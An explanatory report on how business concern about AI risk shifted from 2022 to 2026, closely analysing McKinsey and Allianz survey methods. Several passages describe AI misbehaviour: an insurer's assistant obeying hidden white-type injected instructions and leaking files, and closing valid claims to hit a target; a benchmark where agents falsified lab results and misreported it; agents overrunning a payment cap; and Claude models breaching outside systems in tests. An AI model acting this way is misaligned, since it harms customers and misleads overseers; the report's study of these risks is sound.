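# How Businesses' View of AI Risk Changed After Generative AI, 2022 to 2026

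## What businesses fear from generative AI, and how it can be measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Companies began to use it widely after the American firm OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they soon had to decide how dangerous it was to them, whether to allow it, where to trust it and how much to spend on making it safer. Most of the concerns they have expressed since then fall into four groups. The software may state falsehoods (hallucination) or expose the company to leaks and attacks (security). The company may have to pay for what the software says or does (liability). The software may also pursue something other than what the company wanted (misalignment, though few managers would use that word).

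### From prediction models to agents

Companies used AI long before 2022. A bank might use a model to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a retailer might use one to forecast next week's sales. Each model did one task, had a specialist team to maintain it, and produced a number that could later be checked against the actual result. A poor credit model could lose the bank money, but it couldn't produce a message offering a customer a discount that didn't exist.

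ChatGPT belongs to a different class, general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Any employee with a browser could now use one to draft a contract or summarise a customer's file, whether or not the company had approved it. The output was free text on any subject, and often there was no later sales figure to check it against. Firms had designed their approval and testing routines for a known model with a known task, and those routines worked poorly for a tool that an accountant might use for five different tasks in a morning.

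From 2025 companies also began to use AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps themselves, such as searching a database, editing a file and sending an order. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on loose AI vocabulary, economists use "agent" for almost any actor, while engineers typically mean a program that maps inputs to outputs. Two managers who both report "using agents" may therefore have different software in mind. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, included a definition in its question, describing agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own.

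When AI only drafts a letter, a person can catch mistakes before it goes out, but an agent can send the letter before anyone checks it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as the greater reliability risk for that reason. The companion volume to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls agents a fast-growing source of risk and counts those risks as a leading obstacle to companies adopting agents.

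### Developers and deployers

Few of the companies that use these models trained them. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an insurer or a hospital normally pays to use one that another company built. The company that trains a model is the developer, and a company that uses AI in its own work or products is a deployer, or adopter. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, similarly distinguishes a "provider", which develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, from a "deployer", which uses a system under its own authority.

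One company can be both a deployer and a developer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, classified the 100 largest listed companies in the world and found 96 deployers and 13 developers of general-purpose models, so at least nine are both. A deployer can also become a provider, with a provider's duties, under conditions set out in Article 25 of the EU AI Act (*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, 2025).

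The distinction determines who can fix each problem. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a vision model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to process returned goods. The hospital risks the model working less well on darker skin, and the retailer risks fraudsters learning to fool it. Both control how they use the model but had no control over how the developer trained it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated who should address each of 24 AI risks. The median rating held developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of the risks. A deployer can check outputs, restrict what the software can access, or change supplier, but it needs a developer to make a model with different dispositions.

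### The four concerns at one insurer

A hypothetical home insurer has a month of problems with the claims assistant it gives its customers. The insurer built the assistant by connecting a rented general-purpose model to its policy documents, customer records and claims system. The assistant answers questions, reads whatever claimants send in, and can approve or close small claims without human review.

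A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, an insurer's AI assistant might tell a customer that her policy covers burst pipes during absences of up to sixty days when the policy contains no such term. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "confabulation" instead and explains that models produce true and false sentences by the same process, predicting the next word from statistical patterns in their training text. Most business surveys use "inaccuracy", which also covers wrong sums and out-of-date facts.

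Another claimant attaches a document containing an instruction in white type, invisible on the page, to add the last ten claim files to the reply. The assistant complies, and the claimant receives strangers' addresses and lists of their valuables. Security specialists call this prompt injection, which NIST's *prompt injection* glossary entry describes as an attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's document together, and cannot reliably tell which part has authority. Businesses also count attacks that criminals carry out with AI as security risks. A fraudster who generates photographs of a flooded kitchen would be a problem for this insurer even if the insurer used no AI.

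Meanwhile, the customer with the pipes goes abroad for six weeks, comes home to a ruined floor, and files a claim. She has the assistant's answer in writing. If the insurer has to honour it, as a Canadian airline had to honour its chatbot's answer in 2024, the insurer has a liability, meaning legal and financial responsibility for what its AI says or does. Whether the developer pays part of the cost depends largely on its contract with the insurer.

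The claims manager has told the assistant to close 90% of claims within five days. The assistant marks claims as withdrawn whenever a document arrives late, even if the claim is valid, which makes the results on the dashboard look excellent. The manager wanted customers to get a quick decision, but the assistant pursued only the closure target. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intends.

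People disagree about what counts as "misalignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word only for systems with goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. In common use, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, it describes any system that behaves in unintended ways. To apply the stricter definition, the insurer would need to know why the assistant closed the claims, and the logs may not show that. Surveys tend to avoid the question by using a term such as "unintended action", which covers any case where an agent exceeds its instructions or permissions, whatever the cause.

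Behaviour like the closed claims is easy to produce in simulations. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 mock workplaces in which an agent's performance target conflicted with its rules. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients a day, but the database held only 30, plus 25 whose lab results were just over the limit. The agent overwrote the 25 results and reported that it had corrected the data. A panel of four AI judges scored every run, and in the 2026 version of the study, nine of the twelve models committed deliberate violations in at least a quarter of their runs. The rate was 62.8% for Grok 4.20, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs. Violations still occurred when the prompt mentioned the target without demanding that the agent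 meet it. However, Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, and they warn that the rates do not estimate how often such incidents happen in real deployments.

*EAIR* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's concern. In its simulated customer-service operation, several agents could each approve compensation payments of up to $20, under a cap of $40 for the quarter. Spending passed the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those it did so through payments that were each within an agent's authority. Pressure to hit targets explains only part of this, since such overruns happened in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. A manager could fairly call the result misalignment, poor bookkeeping or a badly designed permission.

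### One event, several labels

This ambiguity is common. "Hallucination" describes an output and "liability" describes who pays for the consequences, so one sentence about burst pipes fits both labels. The leaked claim files are a security failure, a privacy breach and, in Europe, probably an offence against data-protection law. Expert classifications also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies the airline chatbot's invented fare as "hallucination", and a privacy breach in which an agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool as "tool use failure". NIST suggests sorting risks into technical faults, human misuse and harms to society, but lists data privacy under all three.

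A real incident in 2026 was classified in several ways within weeks. In July the developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first described the incident as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to the news site Forkast. The harness is the software that runs the test. In *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributed the incident to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

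Someone who fills in a questionnaire has less time than any of these people, and a fixed list to choose from. Tinkoff and colleagues offered respondents 15 risks, with neither liability nor misalignment among them. Saeri and colleagues coded company documents against the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that includes misalignment and has no heading for liability. The insurer's month would come out roughly like this:

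| Event at the insurer | Concern | Nearest options in Tinkoff and colleagues | Nearest categories in Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy term | Hallucination | Inaccuracy | False information |
| Customer files sent to a stranger | Security | Personal privacy; perhaps cybersecurity | AI security vulnerabilities; loss of privacy |
| Insurer has to honour the invented term | Liability | None; regulatory compliance or reputation come closest | None |
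| Valid claims closed to meet a target | Misalignment | Unauthorized or unintended action | AI misalignment; capability and robustness |

A claims director who worries about lawsuits has to tick "inaccuracy" or "regulatory compliance", so the published results don't show the worry about lawsuits. Someone who ticks "unauthorized or unintended action" may fear deceptive AI, or may once have given a chatbot the wrong password. McKinsey's two security options both concern attacks that use AI, so they don't quite fit the claimant's white type, which was an attack on the insurer's own AI. The lists also change from year to year. McKinsey's separate survey on responsible AI, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), added a category for the governance of agents only this year, so there is no earlier score to compare it with.

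### Where the evidence comes from

Surveys are the most common source. Consultancies, insurers and security firms ask managers which AI risks worry them, but each answer records only what one person believed, or was willing to say, about a company they may know only partly. The averages can also shift depending on who responds. Government agencies such as the US Census Bureau sample from a known population of businesses, but they mainly ask whether firms use AI at all.

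Annual reports carry more legal weight. Public companies in the United States must file a Form 10-K with a section on "risk factors", the dangers they consider material to investors. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without managing it. Companies' conduct, such as banning a tool, insisting on a contract clause or buying insurance, is harder to fake because it takes money or effort, but outsiders see only some of it and seldom learn the reason.

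### What a survey percentage means

Survey questions about AI risk commonly measure either relevance, the share of respondents who call a risk relevant to their company, or mitigation, the share whose company is working to reduce it. McKinsey asked about both in April 2023, and *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward*, a summary in the accountancy magazine FM, presents the answers side by side.

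Neither relevance nor mitigation measures risk in the technical sense. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and NIST's definition is almost the same. A manager who calls hallucination relevant has given neither. Mitigation is closer to behaviour, but it doesn't measure effort or success. The survey would count the invented insurer as working to mitigate inaccuracy whether it emailed its staff a reminder to double-check the assistant or rebuilt the assistant so that every answer quoted the policy word for word. A gap between relevance and mitigation is also hard to interpret. It may mean neglect, or that the risk is new, or that the company knows of no remedy worth buying.

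Survey percentages tend to add up to more than 100 because respondents may tick as many risks as they like. If 60 of 100 managers tick inaccuracy, 50 tick cybersecurity and 40 tick regulatory compliance, the shares sum to 150% and the average manager has ticked 1.5 boxes. The 60 who ticked inaccuracy did not necessarily consider it the biggest risk, because nobody was asked to rank the risks. If the next year's figures are 70, 65 and 60, every concern appears to have grown. The average manager now ticks 1.95 boxes, which could reflect deeper worry, wider use of AI or respondents more willing to go through the whole list.

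Splitting an option also makes answers harder to compare across years. McKinsey's list had one cybersecurity entry in 2023 and two in 2026. Suppose 50 managers tick cybersecurity one year, and the next year, when the list has two narrower options, 35 managers tick one and 30 tick the other. The number worried about cybersecurity is then between 35, if everyone in the smaller group ticked both, and 65, if no one did. Comparing either new figure with the old 50 shows a fall, though the total may not have fallen.

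## The McKinsey surveys, 2022 to 2026

McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI since 2017 and about its risks since 2019. No other general survey of companies tracks those risks from before ChatGPT to the middle of 2026. But McKinsey changed the questions several times, and those changes probably caused some of the largest swings in the figures.

McKinsey runs every survey online. Respondents come from all regions, industries and ranks, and McKinsey adjusts for uneven response rates by weighting each answer by the share of world GDP held by the respondent's country. Senior people give a large share of the answers. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues counted 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, of whom 654 held C-level posts, such as chief executive or finance chief, and another 424 were executives or senior managers below that level.

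McKinsey asks the risk questions only of respondents whose organisations use AI in at least one business function, so the risk figures exclude companies that have not adopted AI because they consider it too dangerous.

| Wave | Dates of survey | Respondents | Share whose organisations use AI | Risk question covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | May and August 2022 | 1,492 | 50% | AI overall |
| 2023 | April 2023 | 1,684 | 55% | Generative AI |
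| Early 2024 | 22 February to 5 March 2024 | About 1,360 | 72% | Generative AI |
| Mid-2024 | 16 to 31 July 2024 | 1,491 | 78% | Generative AI |
| 2025 | 25 June to 29 July 2025 | 1,993 | 88% | AI overall |
| 2026 | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | 1,719 | 89% | AI overall |

McKinsey's recent reports don't reproduce the survey question on risk, so the chart headings are the closest guide to its wording. The heading for the 2024 waves reads "Gen-AI-related risks that organizations are working to mitigate". The 2025 heading covered both mitigation and "negative consequences" over the past year, and the 2026 heading covered only mitigation again, this time of "AI-related risks". McKinsey published relevance figures for 2023, but its reports on the last three waves contain none.

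### 2022: the baseline before ChatGPT

McKinsey collected the 2022 answers at least three months before ChatGPT came out. The questionnaire defined AI as a machine's ability to perform cognitive functions that people associate with human minds, and to use them for physical tasks such as driving. Among companies that had adopted AI, the most common capability was robotic process automation (39%), software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures from one system to another. Only 11% had built transformers, the type of model ChatGPT uses, into their products or processes. Respondents who ticked a risk that year were probably thinking of fraud filters or forecasting tools.

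McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) reported no substantial increase since 2019 in the mitigation of any AI risk, although the average number of AI capabilities in use had doubled, from 1.9 in 2018 to 3.8 in 2022. Of the 744 respondents whose organisations used AI, 51% reported work to mitigate cybersecurity risks. The average organisation was managing two AI-related risks. Michael Chui, a McKinsey partner who worked on the survey, told VentureBeat that five years earlier he would have expected far more companies to be recognising and managing these risks by 2022. He attributed the better record of the most successful AI users to "maturity", and noted that companies have managed cybersecurity for longer than other AI risks.

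So companies had already spent three years adding AI without doing more about its risks before anyone could blame the speed of generative AI.

### 2023 and 2024: generative AI only

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, McKinsey's survey asked about the risks of generative AI rather than AI in general. Among respondents at organisations using AI, 56% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, 53% cybersecurity, 46% intellectual property infringement and 45% regulatory compliance. Only 32% reported working to mitigate inaccuracy, and 38% cybersecurity.

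The introduction to McKinsey's *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*, an interview with two of the firm's specialists, compares the 38% with the previous year's 51%. The drop may reflect the change of question rather than companies relaxing about AI security in the year generative AI reached their staff. In 2022, a bank that protected its credit models against tampering could select cybersecurity. In 2023, it could do so only if it was also addressing cybersecurity in generative AI, and many AI users had little generative AI to protect. According to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*, 33% of organisations regularly used generative AI in 2023, while 55% used AI of some kind. About two in five of the AI users who answered the risk question therefore worked somewhere that did not regularly use generative AI.

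This could have a large effect on the percentages. If every company managing the cybersecurity risks of generative AI also used it regularly, the 38% of AI users would be about 63% of generative AI users. By the same calculation, the 32% for inaccuracy would become 53%. These are upper limits, since a company can also manage a risk by banning the tool. When McKinsey went back to asking about AI overall in 2025, the figure for cybersecurity was 51%, the same as in 2022, so the new question probably caused the fall from 51% to 38%.

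McKinsey ran the survey twice in 2024. In February and March, 65% of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI, and 44% reported at least one negative consequence from it. In July, 71% reported regular use and 47% reported at least one negative consequence, which the firm regarded as little change.

*The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported the July results eight months later. Companies had become more likely since early 2024 to be managing risks related to inaccuracy, cybersecurity and intellectual property infringement. According to MarketingProfs, a publisher for marketing professionals, inaccuracy and cybersecurity were the risks companies most often mitigated, with intellectual property and regulatory compliance also near the top. The report's chart shows each risk as a line from April 2023 through both 2024 surveys but gives no percentages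 along the lines.

The chart's heading lists inaccuracy, intellectual property and privacy as the risks with rising mitigation. It omits cybersecurity, although mitigation of that risk had risen since early 2024. The omission could be explained if cybersecurity mitigation fell after April 2023 and had only returned to its earlier level by July 2024.

Singla and colleagues also asked who managed AI risk and compliance. Among organisations using AI, 57% ran it from a fully central unit, 30% shared it between the centre and the business functions, and 13% left it entirely to the functions. It was the most centralised element of AI deployment in the survey. A sales manager who fills in the questionnaire may therefore know little about what a central risk team is doing, and McKinsey cannot check the answer.

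### 2025: AI overall again, with consequences

For the 2025 wave McKinsey returned to AI of every kind, and 1,753 respondents at AI-using organisations answered the risk questions. The shares working to mitigate each of the leading risks, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), were:

- Inaccuracy: 54%
- Cybersecurity: 51%
- Regulatory compliance: 43%
- Intellectual property infringement: 38%
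- Personal and individual privacy: 38%
- Unauthorized or unintended action: 28%
- Explainability (whether anyone can say why a system gave the answer it gave): 28%
- Organisational reputation: 27%

Inaccuracy and cybersecurity were the only risks that more than half of organisations were mitigating. The percentages for all the risks on the chart add up to about 370, so the average organisation was mitigating between three and four. McKinsey rounds this to four and compares it with two in 2022. This comparison is fairer than any with 2023 or 2024 because both surveys asked about AI overall, but it is still imperfect because the later survey's longer list gave respondents more risks to select. McKinsey also reports that more companies were managing certain risks than in 2022, including privacy, explainability, reputation and regulatory compliance. Cybersecurity is not among them, as one would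 expect if it stood at 51% in both years.

The figure for inaccuracy rose from 32% in 2023 to 54%. Some of the increase may be progress, but it could also come from more companies having generative AI output to check. Counting only regular users of generative AI, the 2023 figure was already 53%.

The 2025 report has the most detailed published answers about harm. About 51% of respondents at organisations using AI reported at least one negative consequence in the past year. Inaccuracy was the most common, reported by 30%, followed by explainability at 14%. Every other risk was reported by 11% or fewer, including cybersecurity and unauthorized or unintended action. Respondents who reported any harm named a little more than two kinds on average.

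For each risk on McKinsey's list, companies were also more likely to be working on it if it had already hurt them. Companies may be learning from accidents, but the survey can't show which came first. A company that starts checking its chatbot's answers will find errors it had previously missed, and will then report both the mitigation and the harm.

The same problem affects the results for what McKinsey calls AI high performers, the roughly 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. They reported more negative consequences than other respondents, particularly over intellectual property and regulatory compliance, and also more mitigation. Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner, suggested that these companies probably use AI in critical work that needs close monitoring. They had also deployed twice as many AI applications as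 the others, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. A company that reports many problems may therefore be one that uses AI heavily and monitors it well.

### 2026: a chart in two groups

Tinkoff and colleagues published mitigation figures for 2026 but no new figures for relevance or negative consequences. Of the 1,719 respondents, 1,521 worked at organisations that used AI. The chart splits these into 92 high performers and 1,429 others, without giving a total.

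The missing total would be close to the figure for the others, who make up 94% of AI users. For example, if 60% of the high performers and 30% of the others were mitigating some risk, the share across all 1,521 respondents would be 31.8%. (This ignores McKinsey's country weights, which could shift it slightly.) The bar for the others therefore best represents the ordinary company using AI. The bar for high performers is based on 92 answers, so sampling error alone could move it by about ten points in either direction.

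No bar in either group is above 56%, and only three of the thirty bars for risks pass 50%. The total for all AI users must lie between the two groups' figures, so no risk can have a total above 56%. Mitigation of inaccuracy was at 54% in 2025, so it can have risen by at most two points, in a year when the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

The overall amount of mitigation doesn't seem to have jumped either. The chart's bars for both groups add up to just over 860 percentage points. High performers report managing more risks than the others, so the others must account for less than half of that total, or at most 4.3 risks per respondent, compared with an average of about 3.7 for all AI users in 2025. Part of any increase would also come from splitting the cybersecurity option.

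High performers were much more likely than others to be working on two risks: attacks that use AI to exploit technical vulnerabilities, and unauthorized or unintended actions. These are the largest differences that Tinkoff and colleagues single out. High performers were also 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling up agentic AI, which suggests that companies begin to worry about unintended actions once they have software that can take actions. That remains a guess, because there were only 92 high performers and no earlier figures for the group.

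Comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 surveys are safer than usual because 552 people answered both, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that their answers matched the pattern of the whole sample. They published no separate risk figures for these repeat respondents, so we can't tell whether the same people changed their minds about risk.

### From 13 options to 15

The list of possible answers grew from 13 risks in 2023 and 2024 to 15 in 2026. In 2025 McKinsey added "unauthorized or unintended action". In 2026 it replaced the single cybersecurity option with two, one for AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities and one for AI-driven social engineering, in which criminals use AI to trick people into handing over money or passwords.

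Inaccuracy probably joined McKinsey's list of risks in 2023. McKinsey named four risks that more companies were managing in 2025 than in 2022, but inaccuracy was not among them, although it topped the 2025 chart. Most likely, there was no 2022 figure to compare it with. That would make sense, because McKinsey had less reason to treat false output as a separate risk when its questionnaire was about forecasting tools and computer vision.

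The table below shows the share of respondents at organisations using AI who said their organisation was working to mitigate each risk. It uses one survey wave per year and the answer options closest to the four concerns of hallucination, security, misalignment and liability.

| Risk | 2022 (AI overall) | April 2023 (generative AI) | July 2024 (generative AI) | 2025 (AI overall) | 2026 (AI overall) |
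|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Probably not asked | 32% | Not published | 54% | Total not published; at most 56% |
| Cybersecurity | 51% | 38% | Not published | 51% | Two options; totals not published |
| Unauthorized or unintended action | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 28% | Total not published; at most 56% |
| Legal liability | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

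Only the 2022 and 2025 columns cover the same subject and have a published total, and cybersecurity is the only one of these risks with a figure in both.

### The separate trust survey

Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey also ran its AI Trust Maturity Survey, the source of its *State of AI trust in 2026*. The survey covered people responsible for AI governance at about 500 organisations. Of the respondents, 74% named inaccuracy as a risk and 72% named cybersecurity. Concerns about security and risk were the most common barrier to scaling up AI agents.

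This 74% is not directly comparable with the 56% of April 2023, because the two surveys questioned different groups. The 2023 survey went to respondents of every rank and function, most of whose jobs do not involve managing AI risk. Suppose that 15% of them were responsible for AI governance, and that 74% of those people and 53% of everyone else considered inaccuracy relevant. The overall figure would have been 56%, so the 18-point difference could arise without any growth in concern about inaccuracy.

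The subject also changed. The 2023 question was about generative AI, which many of the responding companies were not yet using regularly. By the winter of 2025, respondents to the trust survey were also thinking about agents. To measure a trend, McKinsey would have to ask the 2023 question again with the same mix of respondents as in 2023, and its later reports contain no sign that it has.

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reuses results from the trust survey, so matching percentages in the two publications come from the same survey.

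About 8% of organisations in the trust survey reported an AI incident, whereas 51% of respondents in the general survey of mid-2025 had reported a negative consequence. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. To a governance officer, an "incident" is likely to mean an event serious enough to log and investigate. If a chatbot gave a colleague the wrong holiday allowance, that would be a negative consequence of inaccuracy, but few companies would log it as an incident. Neither figure measures how often AI costs companies serious money.

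### Hallucination, security, liability and misalignment in the series

Companies in these surveys report more problems from inaccuracy than from any other AI risk, and in 2025 more of them were working on it than on any other risk. Inaccuracy is the concern with the best evidence, but the 2025 question covered all AI, not just generative AI, so a sales forecast that was 20% too high would count as inaccuracy, as would an invented court case.

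The surveys have less detail on what companies do about inaccuracy. In July 2024 Singla and colleagues asked how much generative AI output employees checked before use. Employees checked everything at 27% of the organisations, and a fifth or less at 30%. Respondents in law and other professional services were much more likely than others to report full checks, which makes sense because a false statement in their work can reach a court or a client. Larger companies managed more risks overall but were no more likely than smaller ones to be managing inaccuracy, so money and staff do not seem to have been the main obstacle. A company that wants fewer false statements can have people read the output, which removes much of the time saved, or wait for a better model, which takes a large company no effort.

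Half of AI users were working on security risks in 2025, but no more than 11% had suffered harm from them. For inaccuracy, the figures were 54% and 30%. Chui's remark about the longer history of cybersecurity helps explain the wider gap, since many firms already had a security department, a budget and suppliers, and could add AI to their work. The low rate of reported harm could mean that this preparation succeeds, that companies miss some attacks, or that respondents outside the security team never hear of them. Larger organisations were much more likely than smaller ones to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks in July 2024, as one would expect of the companies with the most customer data and specialists.

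None of the surveys' answer lists from 2023 onwards includes liability. The closest options are regulatory compliance (43% mitigating in 2025) and intellectual property infringement (38%), which cover only particular kinds of legal trouble. Legal exposure may grow with use. High performers reported more trouble than others with these two risks in 2025, and in July 2024 13% of respondents at AI-using organisations reported hiring AI compliance specialists in the past year, compared with 6% who reported hiring AI ethics specialists. Those compliance hires may be a response to regulators more than to customers' lawsuits.

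On misalignment, the general survey has only one ambiguous option, included in two waves. "Unauthorized or unintended action" drew 28% in 2025, level with explainability and about half the figure for inaccuracy. McKinsey's chart label doesn't specify who acts, so it could cover an employee who uses a tool without permission as well as an agent that deletes the wrong files. McKinsey added the option in a year when it also asked companies in detail about agents, and the trust survey found that security and risk hold back the use of agents. Both suggest that companies are starting to treat what AI does, as well as what it states, as a business risk. In 2026, one in five respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had constrained their organisations' use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues published no matching figure for risk, so the general survey can't yet show whether fear of unintended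 action has led any company to use less AI or pay for a safer kind.

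## Surveys of risk managers and security managers

The German insurer Allianz surveys risk managers every year, asking each to choose up to three risks from a list that includes AI, cyber attacks, floods, strikes and war. Risk managers have to compare such dangers in their work because one budget covers them all. McKinsey asked managers about AI risks separately from other dangers, so its results don't show whether inaccuracy, for example, worried them more than a factory fire.

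McKinsey's relevance question had respondents rate each risk separately. Surveys that make respondents choose between risks produce a ranking, which measures priority. For example, the risk manager of a chemical plant, asked to choose three risks, might name fire, ransomware and the price of gas. Over the next year her worry about AI doubles but stays below her worry about those three, so she leaves AI out again. The year after that, her worry about AI doesn't change, but gas becomes cheap and she names AI instead.

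AI can therefore rise in a ranking because another danger has receded, or fall because something worse has happened, even if respondents have become more worried about AI.

### The Allianz Risk Barometer, 2022 to 2026

Allianz (2026) surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025 for the 2026 edition of its Risk Barometer. Respondents picked the industry they knew best and named up to three risks they considered most important. Allianz gave each choice equal weight. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, AI second with 32%, and business interruption third with 29%. The option covering AI had ranked tenth a year earlier.

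Allianz surveys its customers, brokers and trade organisations, as well as its own underwriters, risk consultants and claims specialists. It describes them all as risk management experts, but not all of them manage risk for a company that might use AI. Allianz doesn't publish the size of each group, and it counts an underwriter's answer the same as a client's.

The published shares add up to roughly 270% or 280% in every edition since 2022, so the average respondent uses about 2.7 of the three choices, and most would have to drop another risk to add AI.

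| Edition | Respondents | Option covering AI | Examples in the option's wording | Place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,650 | New technologies | AI, self-driving and electric vehicles, 3D printing, Internet of Things, nanotechnology, blockchain, 5G | 12th | 9% |
| 2023 | 2,712 | New technologies | AI, self-driving and electric vehicles, nanotechnology, blockchain, 5G | 14th | 6% |
| 2024 | 3,069 | New technologies | AI, self-driving and electric vehicles, lithium-ion batteries, the Metaverse | 12th | 9% |
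| 2025 | 3,778 | New technologies | AI, connected or autonomous machines | 10th | 10% |
| 2026 | 3,338 | Artificial intelligence | Implementation challenges, liability exposures, misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 32% |

Allianz (2022) ran its survey in October and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. It listed AI as one of eight examples under "New technologies", so a parts maker worried about electric cars and a bank worried about its own credit model would have chosen the same answer.

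In the next edition, Allianz (2023) added an option for an energy crisis, which 22% of respondents chose. The share choosing macroeconomic developments, such as inflation, rose from 11% to 25%. Together, these two options gained 36 percentage points that had gone to other risks the year before. "New technologies" fell from 9% to 6%. Cyber incidents fell from 44% to 34% but still ranked first. Allianz bases its trend arrows on rank, so the arrow beside cyber incidents showed no change.

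In October and November 2023, Allianz (2024) ran its first survey since ChatGPT's release. "New technologies" came twelfth with 9%, the same place as in the 2022 edition. This is consistent with McKinsey's 2023 finding that most respondents at companies using AI considered inaccuracy relevant, since a manager can think AI's invented answers matter and still rank them below ransomware, fire and flood. Some respondents who worried about generative AI probably chose the cyber option. In a January 2024 press release, Allianz described criminals trying out the technology to automate and speed up their attacks.

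"New technologies" then rose two places to tenth, though its share grew by only one point, to 10%. It moved up because the shortage of skilled workers fell from 12% to 9% and the energy crisis from 12% to 8%, putting both below it (Allianz, 2025). A one-point change could be due to chance even in a random sample of this size, and Allianz's sample is not random. Allianz presented the result as a return to the top ten after five years. The option had ranked higher, at ninth, in the 2020 edition, before most businesses had heard of generative AI.

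### A new name and 22 more points

AI became a separate option in the 2026 edition, with wording that covers several different risks. "Implementation challenges" might mean a project that runs over budget or a system that gives wrong answers. "Liability exposures" covers legal risk, which McKinsey's list omits. "Misinformation / disinformation" suggests fake videos of a chief executive, which can harm a company even if it uses no AI.

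Allianz discloses the renaming in its notes on method but still plots AI's rankings from 2021 to 2026 as one continuous series. It is more careful in its ten-year chart, which omits some risks because the categories have changed.

The new name may have raised the figure because people scanning a list of about twenty dangers are more likely to notice "Artificial intelligence" than "New technologies". The new examples may also have attracted worries that respondents used to place under another heading. Loss of reputation, for instance, fell from 7% to 4% when misinformation appeared under AI. Allianz points out that AI rose in every region and among companies of every size, but a new label would also have affected all of them at once.

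Even so, concern probably grew. Otherwise, the change of name alone would have more than tripled the option's share, even though AI was already the first example under the old name. The published figures don't show how much of the 22-point rise came from the new label and how much from greater concern. To separate the two, Allianz would have had to show the old wording to some respondents. The 2027 edition should offer the first fair comparison, if the wording stays the same.

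AI's 22-point gain came at the expense of other options, twelve of which lost share between the 2025 and 2026 editions, most by one to three points. Natural catastrophes fell eight points, from 29% to 21%, which Allianz attributes partly to a quiet 2025 hurricane season. A bad season might have kept some of those votes away from AI. Business interruption slipped from 31% to 29%. Had it stayed at 31%, AI's lead over it would have been one point instead of three.

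Allianz also lists seven countries where AI came first: Australia, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Greece, Hungary and Mexico. It was fourth in the United States and eighth in France. Allianz publishes country tables with as few as 15 respondents, and the rankings vary a lot from year to year. In Belgium, "New technologies" tied for third in 2022 with 25%, or seven of 28 respondents (Allianz, 2022). A year later it was not in the Belgian top ten.

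### Dangerous, and mostly worth it

Allianz also asked 1,084 respondents how AI was affecting their industry. Of these, 44% saw more benefits than risks and 19% saw more risks than benefits. Another 25% didn't know yet, and 12% saw no effect either way.

Allianz reports these as the views of all its respondents. But 1,084 is 32% of 3,338, the same as the share who had chosen AI as a top risk, so Allianz probably put the question only to them. If so, people who had just named AI among the three greatest dangers to their industry were more than twice as likely to call it a net benefit as a net risk. Managers who call AI a top risk may want insurance or better controls, but few seem to want less AI.

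The previous edition's question was different, so comparing the two results is weak evidence that opinion has soured slightly. In that edition, 50% saw more benefits and 15% more risks. The question had 1,450 respondents, the same number who answered Allianz's question about cyber threats, and 38% of that year's sample had chosen cyber incidents, so the answers probably came from people worried about cyberattacks. It also had no "don't know yet" option, which a quarter of respondents chose in the 2026 edition.

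The 2026 edition of Allianz's survey groups AI risks into categories but doesn't give percentages for them, so readers can't tell how many of the 32% of respondents who cited AI had each risk in mind. Operational risks include "failed or misaligned systems" and errors that spread through automated work. Legal risks include liability for harm that AI causes, and reputational risks include biased decisions and false information. According to Allianz's press release, respondents expect liability concerns in particular to grow.

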